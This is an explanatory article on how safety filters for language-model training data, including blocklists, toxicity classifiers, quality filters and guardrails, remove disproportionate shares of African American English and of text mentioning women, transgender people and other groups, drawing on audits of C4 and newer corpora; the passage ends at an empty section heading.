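# Safety-motivated data filtering and the loss of underrepresented users' data

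## How a data filter can remove one group's data more than another's

Data filtering means using a rule or a score to delete examples from an AI model's training set, before or during training. Developers filter to raise quality and save computing time. They also filter for safety, so that the model is less likely to insult people, help with weapons or obey an instruction that an attacker hid in the data. Training sets are far too large for people to read, so developers use a list of forbidden words, a classifier or a number computed from a model to decide what to delete. Each of these methods can unintentionally remove a larger share of one dialect, language, subject or type of task than of others. The model may then work less well for the people whose text was removed.

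### Training, loss and gradients

A large language model usually learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. Filtering at this stage can remove almost all of the original text. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered version of the web archive Common Crawl, keeps about 1% of it, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a much smaller dataset, typically instructions paired with good answers.

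Loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. With the vocabulary that Mohri and colleagues used, guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 10.8. The best of their models trained on a small sample of the web reached 3.37. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, about as good as a uniform guess among seven tokens.

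Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. An example's gradient is a vector that lists how fast the example's loss would change if each parameter changed, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient norm is the length of this vector, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) writes as ‖∇L‖₂. It measures how much one example would change the parameters.

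Gradient alignment concerns the direction in which training on an example would change the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use what amounts to a dot product to compare a candidate example's gradient with the gradients of a reference set, such as unsafe answers. A high score means training on the candidate would push the model in the same direction as training on the unsafe answers, even if the candidate looks harmless.

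### What safety filters are for

Developers delete data for four safety reasons. The first is offensive content, which *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that drives people out of a discussion. The second is dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which developers remove on the theory that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. The third is poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that train the model to behave in unwanted ways. Some defences against it discard contributions that differ too much from the others. The fourth is safety drift, in which a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests often refuses less reliably after further fine-tuning, even if nothing in the new data looks harmful.

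### Three causes of uneven removal

A group's removal rate is the share of its examples that a filter deletes. The removal ratio is one group's removal rate divided by another's. A ratio well above one can have three different causes.

The classifier may make more mistakes on one group's text. A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and a word that is an insult in one community can be a greeting in another. Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which detoxifying the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities. Quality filters may also remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), because developers often train them with well-edited text such as Wikipedia as examples of good writing.

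A score can also be accurate and still run high for a group because the training data contained little text like the group's. African American English is the best-measured case. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, checked the vocabulary of American tweets against a list of 627,685 words. Of the words that leaned heavily towards African American users, 79.1% were missing from the list, compared with 58.2% of those that leaned towards white users. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that the dialect is underrepresented in modern open pretraining sets, which would be expected to raise loss. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, found higher perplexity on the African American tweets at every model size, and the gap did not close as the models grew. *Classist Tools* (2024) also found higher perplexity for speakers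 of lower social class in dialogue from British and American shows.

Finally, the unwanted material may really be more common in the group's data. A support forum for harassment victims quotes a lot of abuse, and a microbiology archive contains more hazardous biology than a cooking site. The filter then works as its designers intended, and the dispute is over how much harmless text they should remove along with the harmful text.

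Removal rates alone don't show whether a classifier is biased against a group or the group's documents really do contain more unwanted content. The removal rate is the share of documents that are unwanted times the fraction of those the filter catches, plus the share that are acceptable times the fraction of those it removes by mistake. Suppose 2% of each group's documents are unwanted and the filter catches 90% of them. If it also removes 1% of the first group's acceptable documents and 5% of the second's, it removes 2.8% of the first group's data and 6.7% of the second's. But it would also remove 6.7% of the second group's data if it removed only 1% of the acceptable documents and 6.4% of the group's documents were unwanted. To find out which is true, somebody who knows the dialect or the subject has to read a sample of what the filter removed.

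### One threshold, two groups

A small calculation shows how a single loss cut-off affects a minority group. Suppose 95% of the examples come from group A, with an average loss of 2.0, and 5% come from group B, with an average loss of 2.5. Losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Filter | Removed from A | Removed from B | Removed overall | B's share afterwards |
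|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Drop losses above 3.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Drop losses above 2.5 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

The first filter removes only 3% of the data overall but almost a sixth of B's examples, so a developer who looks only at the overall figure will miss B's loss. The removal ratio is also misleading, because it is about 7 for the looser filter and about 3 for the stricter one, yet the stricter filter harms B far more. The important measure for B is coverage, meaning how well the remaining data represent the groups, languages, domains and tasks of the original set.

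How well the filtered data covers a group depends on which examples remain as well as how many. After the cut at 2.5, the surviving half of B has an average loss of about 2.1, close to A's average before any filtering. The filter kept the part of B that the model predicts best and deleted the rest, which is probably the part most distinctive of B.

The half-point gap in this example is modest. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the perplexity of six open-weight models on tweets in African American English and on Standard English versions of the same tweets. Perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on the originals, a gap of very roughly 0.9 to 1.6 in loss. Some of that gap may arise because another language model wrote the Standard English versions, and machine-written text tends to be easy to predict.

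Researchers use cut-offs like these in practice. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on training a code-completion model, discards the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest. Bach and colleagues begin their selection by keeping only examples whose loss is within one standard deviation of the mean, and treat those far above it as outliers. Their rule would delete 31% of group A in the table and about half of group B.

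### Rare examples and wrong ones

High loss can be a sign that an example is mislabelled. When *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) put wrong labels on 10% of the images in three standard datasets, the images with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled. However, correctly labelled but unusual examples also have high loss, because the model has had few similar examples to learn from. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warned that a filter for label errors could discard these exceptions along with the errors.

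*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) examines how ignoring such exceptions affects a model's accuracy. It treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, forming a "long tail". In a set of n examples, many rare subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these lone examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, and they matter because similar examples will appear when people use the model. Others are outliers that will almost never recur. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind it is. If it ignores all lone examples to avoid the outliers, it also loses the useful ones, and a long-tailed distribution contains enough of those to make the model noticeably less accurate.

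Feldman turns this into a bound, which for lone examples reads:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Take n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are alone in their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit these examples is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. The theorem is about learners that fail to fit rare examples, and a learner will fail to fit them if they are deleted and the rest of the data do not reveal their labels.

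The loss of accuracy is also uneven. In one of Feldman's calculations, two groups have equally varied data, but one supplies 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. Halfway limits on memorising single examples lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the large group and about 3.5 for the small group. One defence against data poisoning imposes such a limit by guaranteeing that no single example can shift any prediction by much.

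Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained thousands of models on random subsets and compared models trained with a given image to models trained without it. They found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image in which the models had memorised the training image and it clearly raised accuracy on the test image. When they trained models without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

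Those 888 images were selected because they each depended on one training image, and the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates. The subpopulations are also kinds of picture rather than communities of people. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't estimate how much a dialect would lose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also points out that memorising does harm once wrong labels are common, so the theory applies only where they are uncommon.

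Loss is also an unreliable basis for judging single examples because it changes from one training run to the next. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared loss with other difficulty scores, including GraNd (the gradient norm early in training) and EL2N (an approximation of GraNd that takes less compute). They split an image dataset in half by each score, averaged over five runs. When they repeated this with five new runs, 5% to 20% of the examples switched halves. The scores varied most for the hardest examples, which are the ones a high-loss filter has to classify.

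One fix is to rank examples within each group. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) recommends this for classes of images, because losses in different classes are not comparable. In the two-group example, dropping the worst 3% of each group sets the cutoff at 2.94 for A and 3.44 for B, so B keeps its 5% share. Ranking within groups requires knowing each example's group, and if B's data do contain more errors, more of those errors get through the filter.

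### Text by a group, text about it, and a model that serves it

People who measure a filter's effect on a group may be counting either text that the group's members wrote or text that mentions them. A word list that includes terms for sexual minorities can remove a straight journalist's news report that mentions gay people and keep a gay novelist's chapter that uses none of the listed words. Mentions are easy to count with a list of terms, but researchers usually have to infer authorship because web text rarely comes with the writer's background. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses tweets collected by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, in which a tweet counts as African American if a statistical model puts the probability above 80%. The model combines census figures for the neighbourhood where the user posted with the words of the tweet, so the count will often exclude tweets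 by African Americans who write standard English in mixed neighbourhoods.

How well a model serves the group is a separate question that has to be tested directly. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that language models answered questions consistently more accurately in Standard American English than in African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, changing only the dialect of a post changed the sentiment a model assigned to it in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, even after a check for translation errors. These are failures of capability, but neither result shows that a filter caused them, because the two varieties were unequally common on the web before any filtering.

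Unequal removal does not by itself prove unequal capability, because the remaining text may be enough or the deleted text may have been of little use. Deletions that help a small model can also hurt a large one. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters. From 330 million parameters upwards, with long enough training, the unfiltered text beat all five, including a filter that kept only the 28% it classed as English, even though the test text was English. They did not break their results down by dialect or group, so the size of any group's loss remains unknown. Measuring it would require training two models that differ only in the filter and testing them in the group's own language or on its own tasks.

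## Word lists and toxicity classifiers applied to web text

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train T5, an early large language model. They took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and deleted pages by fixed rules. Most of the rules were about quality, such as those that removed pages with fewer than five sentences or with placeholder text. One rule was meant to remove offensive language, and it deleted any page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which its makers had written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Developers call this kind of list a blocklist.

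Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with an otherwise identical version built without this rule. The rule cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (7.6%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

Longer pages are more likely to be deleted because a single listed word is enough to remove a page. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words are distributed randomly, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing one, and a 1,400-word page has a 13% chance. If a community uses listed words ten times as often, the chance for its 400-word pages is 33%. The rule applies even when the words offend nobody. For example, the list includes "sex" and a form of a racial slur that is less offensive when a Black speaker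 uses it.

### Dialects and identity mentions in C4

Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document, not the identity of its author. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had fitted to tweets and census data. The model estimates the probability that a document is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English or another variety, and they assigned each document to the most probable one.

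| Assigned dialect | Removed by the blocklist | Removal ratio to white-aligned | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 6.8 | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 5.2 | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | 1.2 | about 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1.0 | 97.8% |

The 42% removal rate is the best-known figure in this literature, and it is roughly reproducible. *Data Caricatures* applied the same model to the same corpus and counted 447,032 African American documents before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a removal rate of 37%.

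Many of these documents may not be in African American English. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the model had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts with a model probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those with a probability above 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So the 42% is a removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of African American tweets, and probably fewer than half of those pages are in the dialect. The removal rate for pages that are in the dialect could be higher or lower.

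The researchers also ran a second classifier, which depends less on vocabulary because it detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were less frequent in the African American documents that remained after blocklist filtering than in the unfiltered set. The missing "is" was the most common construction before filtering and far less common afterwards. This suggests that the blocklist removes real dialect, and some kinds more than others.

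Documents in African American English made up only 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist was applied and 0.08% after. Dropping the blocklist would have restored about 166,000 documents in the dialect. That is a large gain, but the dialect would still have accounted for only about one document in 900.

For text about minorities, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns of identity words, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They measured how strongly each was associated with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

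PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ] = log [ P(removal given mention) / P(removal) ]

The second form is the logarithm of a removal ratio that compares documents containing a given word with the whole corpus. A score of zero means that documents with the word are removed at the average rate. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", had the highest scores, above those for racial and ethnic groups. The paper gives only scores for these words, so it has no percentage for gay people comparable to the 42%.

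### How much of the removed text was offensive

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, religion, law, politics, gaming and infant care. Some of the remaining clusters consisted of hate speech, and a cluster about gaming can contain abuse, so the other 69% of the documents cannot all be counted as harmless. Nobody read enough of the documents to estimate how much of the removed text was harmless.

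The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mention "lesbian" and 50 that mention "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" sample and 36% of the "gay" sample to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these documents were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples are small, the margins are wide, at about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Either side of the argument can cite these figures, since the inoffensive documents should have stayed by the researchers' own judgement, but most of the sampled documents were the sort that the list was meant to catch.

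Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text. They also predicted that models trained on the filtered corpus would do badly on text by and about minorities, but did not test this. The blocklist certainly had one small effect on T5. Google built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text, in which the listed words never occur, so the model has no single token for "sex" and processes it as "s" followed by "ex".

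### African American English in other corpora

*Data Caricatures* covers 12 open corpora, including several much newer than C4. The share of documents that the dialect model classed as African American was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a large pool of web text with little filtering, and 0.12% in Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. It was 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.007% in the first RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational value, it was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. The share tends to be lower in more heavily filtered corpora, but the corpora also draw on different sources, so filtering can't explain all of the difference.

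The researchers also asked whether the surviving documents represent the dialect well. About 12% of the African American documents in C4 shared long runs of words with hip-hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before the blocklist was applied. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a person. Some of the others came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things, and a few were in another variety, such as Hawaiian Creole.

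The annotators judged fewer texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the filtered corpus than in the unfiltered one, but they still considered 28.9% of the filtered texts inappropriate for a model to generate and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These percentages deserve little weight because the annotators hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.19 for inappropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. Still, many of the texts they objected to had passed the blocklist because the writers had misspelled a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks.

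These findings suggest that coverage depends on more than how many documents are kept. A developer who switched off the blocklist would recover some natural writing in African American English, along with more lyrics, advertising and caricature. *Data Caricatures* recommends choosing sources with the help of people who speak the dialect, and notes that transcripts of ordinary conversation are scarce on the web whatever filter a developer uses.

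### Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless dialect

A toxicity classifier ought to make fewer mistakes than a word list because it can take context into account, but it also picks up the mistakes of the people who labelled its training data. The standard reference is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) by Sap and colleagues, summarised by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned this association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or by people who described themselves as African American.

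When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the bias therefore comes from people misjudging a dialect they don't know or haven't recognised, and a developer who collects more labels in the same way will reproduce that bias in a larger dataset.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. In all five cases, the classifiers tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for Standard American English. Sabadin and colleagues also cite later work in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A filter trained on such labels would be more likely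 to remove African American English and keep anti-Black abuse. Another study they cite found that a popular toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, apparently because it scored friendly mock insults as real ones.

All of this concerns tweets, which are short and informal, and classifiers might behave differently on web pages. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text. The researchers took 235,490 African American documents from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number in White Mainstream English, this time requiring a probability of at least 80% from the dialect model. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American documents lower average scores, meaning that they were more likely to remove them. However, developers remove only documents beyond some threshold, so the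 average scores don't show how many documents each filter would delete.

The researchers also ran the filters on African American English from transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The experiment compared these kinds of African American text only with each other, so it can't show whether the filters prefer White Mainstream English in those settings. It does suggest that filters react strongly to genre and its vocabulary. The filters mostly keep speakers' everyday language, which is somewhat reassuring, but web crawls rarely include conversations.

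### Filters that look for good writing

Many developers rely on quality filters to remove pornography and abuse along with spam. OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model. It trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random Common Crawl pages, and kept pages that resembled the first group.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a replica of the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They could use the schools' addresses to match the newspapers with census data. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage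 points higher.

Taken together, though, the published coefficients imply that a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 11 points higher than a same-sized school in a wholly rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost $200,000. Even so, the model explains only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces about the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

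The scores also did not track other measures of quality. They did not differ between reliable and unreliable news outlets, and they correlated only weakly with examiners' marks for English-language essays. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored worse than fiction and non-fiction.

A filter's effect on a group is hard to predict from its design, so developers need to measure it. *Data Caricatures* found that two of the three filters that were not biased against African American English had been trained with Wikipedia as the example of good writing, though one might expect such filters to be especially hard on dialect.

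### Mentions of women and transgender people

C4 is unusual because anyone can see what its makers removed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to learn how developers filter harmful text. They found eight approaches, including blocklists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and unspecified "safety policies". The reports for several leading models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any such filtering. Newer reports tended to contain less detail about filtering than older ones, and few developers had tried to limit its effect on minorities.

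They then tested seven filters on text from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They searched the text for names of people listed in Wikidata, an open database that records gender and place of birth, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
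|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
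| Quality filter based on web articles | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five filters aimed at harmful text affected mentions of women most. Some of the ratios are large, with Dolma's classifier removing three times as many mentions of Western women as of Western men, but the absolute amounts are small. Women's share of all mentions would fall from 21.5% to 21.2% after the C4 blocklist. The quality filter based on web articles would raise it to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large. The choice of quality filter therefore matters far more than the choice of toxicity filter for the overall balance between men and women.

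The occupations of the people removed suggest that at least part of the gap reflects a real difference in what the sentences were about. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The men whom the filters removed had much the same occupations as men in general. Other removals look like errors. The slur-list entries that matched most often included "married to" and "of white", and the most common match from the C4 blocklist was "dick", which must sometimes be a first name in a sample of sentences about named people.

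A second audit covers identity words as well as names. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences from about 100,000 Common Crawl documents: the C4 blocklist, the slur list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrail models, which check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use: Meta's Llama-Guard, the academic model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

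| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |

Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Of the four training-data filters, only the C4 blocklist flagged transgender people more often. The slur list flagged them less often because it contains few words aimed at them. Similarly, the blocklist flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men, while the other three filters flagged both at nearly the same rate. The paper's figures therefore do not support its conclusion that all the filters and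 guardrails flag marginalised groups too often.

Stranisci and colleagues computed these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 76.8% is the share of flagged transgender mentions that the blocklist caught, alone or with another filter. Removal rates for ordinary web text are far lower, and in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study the same blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions.

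This also affects the ratio. Suppose the filters together flag 10% of all sentences that mention cisgender people. The blocklist then removes 4.9% of all sentences that mention them. If the filters also flag 10% of sentences that mention transgender people, the blocklist removes 7.7% of those sentences, and the removal ratio is 1.6, as in the table. If the filters flag 20%, the ratio is 3.2. If they flag only 5%, the ratio is 0.8, meaning the blocklist removes a smaller share of sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people. The paper does not report these overall rates, so readers cannot calculate the removal ratio from its figures.

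The four filters' flag rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77%. If each sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the rates for any group must add up to at least 100%, so either the sample or the thresholds must differ from the paper's description.

The most striking result is that the C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while Llama-Guard's average for other regions was 26.2%. The paper does not report how many sentences mention Central America, only that each region had at least 50 out of a total of 9,975. The slur list flagged 0.2% of the Central America sentences, which implies there were at least 400, since one flagged sentence among fewer would round to a higher rate. The paper also does not report how many documents the sentences came from. Near-uniform rates would be expected if most came from a handful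 of similar pages, such as pornographic listings, and the paper's confidence intervals for flag rates treat every sentence as independent. Without a count of the websites involved, the result justifies inspecting the pages but is not yet evidence of how filters treat Central Americans.

To check the systems' decisions, Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

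These figures probably overstate the filters' error rate, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are the doubtful cases. The students agreed on 85% of sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both usually said "keep", and their kappa was only 0.46. Two students of the same subject also can't represent the views of the groups in question, as the researchers acknowledge. Their verdicts make it likely that many removals are mistakes, in line with what Dodge and colleagues found when they read pages about gay people, but don't establish that nearly nine in ten are.

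### Harmful text that gets through

The filters in these studies also let harmful text through, which makes it harder to justify their deletion of harmless text. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Many of these classifications concerned privacy, copyright or politics, which the filters are not designed to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which most of the filters are designed to detect. One sentence that passed all four filters advertised sex shows on webcam. The number of real misses must be smaller than these counts, because the students rejected nine in ten of the guardrails' classifications.

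Quality filters remove even less of the harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. The filter based on web articles kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those marked as harmful. Deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful ones.

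Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, measured both kinds of error on the same published sets of test sentences in 11 languages, which native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech, for example because they quote it to condemn it. The hateful ones contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows results for three of the languages and three of the five systems: a word list, a toxicity classifier and the Qwen3Guard guardrail, which Stranisci and colleagues also tested.

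| Language | Error | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | harmless text flagged | 52.7% | 51.8% | 26.2% |
| English | hateful text missed | 60.7% | 42.1% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | harmless text flagged | 4.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Arabic | hateful text missed | 100% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | harmless text flagged | 0% | 57.7% | 19.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | hateful text missed | 100% | 18.6% | 77.1% |

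The sentences are deliberately difficult, so error rates would be lower on ordinary web pages. Even so, the word list did worse than chance on the English sentences, flagging a larger share of the harmless ones than of the hateful ones. When Sabadin and colleagues lengthened the list by restoring very common words, it missed 45.7% of the hateful English sentences instead of 60.7%, but it flagged more of the harmless ones, 70.2%.

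The word list wrongly flagged the most text in languages where it had the most entries, and it caught almost no harmful text in languages where it had few. It matched nothing in the Hindi sentences because they were written in Latin letters and its Hindi entries were not. A developer who applied such a list to a multilingual corpus would remove too much text in some languages and almost none in others, and the least protected languages would seem the most fairly treated if judged only by removal rates.

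### The case for filtering, and milder filters

Developers have reasonable grounds for filtering. Much of what they remove is pornography or abuse that few people would want a model to learn from, and toxicity filtering makes models produce less unsafe text, although it has drawbacks that appear only after training. A word list takes almost no compute to run, even on billions of pages, and anybody can read it and see why a page was deleted. The losses are also small for a large group, since removing 6% of white-aligned English still leaves plenty in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. The argument is much weaker for a dialect that makes up a tenth of a percent of the documents before filtering removes two-fifths of them.

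The case for giving up filtering is weaker still because developers have less drastic ways to protect such groups. The simplest is to stop deleting a page over a single word. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, removes a document only when its proportion of profane words passes a threshold, so that documents with isolated profanities are kept. Using a proportion also avoids penalizing documents for their length. It would help less with a dialect in which a listed word is part of everyday speech.

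Another option is to fix the removal rate for each group in advance. For the multilingual model Apertus, developers dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages (*Apertus*, 2025). Ranking within each language protects languages in which the classifier is less accurate, but it does not protect dialects within a language.

Developers can also correct the classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which a model learns to detect toxic sentences while a second component penalises it for relying on signs of African American English. The classifier then flagged substantially fewer harmless tweets in the dialect, with little effect on its ability to detect hate speech. The method needs dialect labels for the training data, and those labels come from the same kind of statistical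 model whose choices the annotators for *Data Caricatures* often rejected.

Newer and larger models make fewer mistakes of both kinds, at least in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well versions of Qwen3Guard rank hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over nine languages, the smallest version scored 0.65 and one about 13 times the size scored 0.81. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. Better classifiers could therefore greatly reduce the conflict between safety and coverage for English without helping the worst-served languages. Qwen3Guard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, so a model of the same size trained for web text might do better. Running such a model over a whole web crawl would also take far more computation than checking a word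 list.

Developers can keep what a filter removes, whichever filter they choose. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi corpus whose developers moved 498,892 documents with high toxicity scores, 0.6% of the total, into a separate published subset. Dodge and colleagues likewise published a version of C4 without the blocklist filter. Four years later, *Data Caricatures* used that version to recount the documents the blocklist had removed and have native speakers read them.

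## Language models trained on detoxified text

When filters remove more of one group's text, it matters to that group if the trained model then serves them worse. Two papers from 2021 measured how detoxification (any attempt to make a model produce less offensive text) affects African American English and text about minorities. Both found harm, and people often cite both as evidence against filtering training data, but only one tested filtering pretraining data.

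### Steering a finished model

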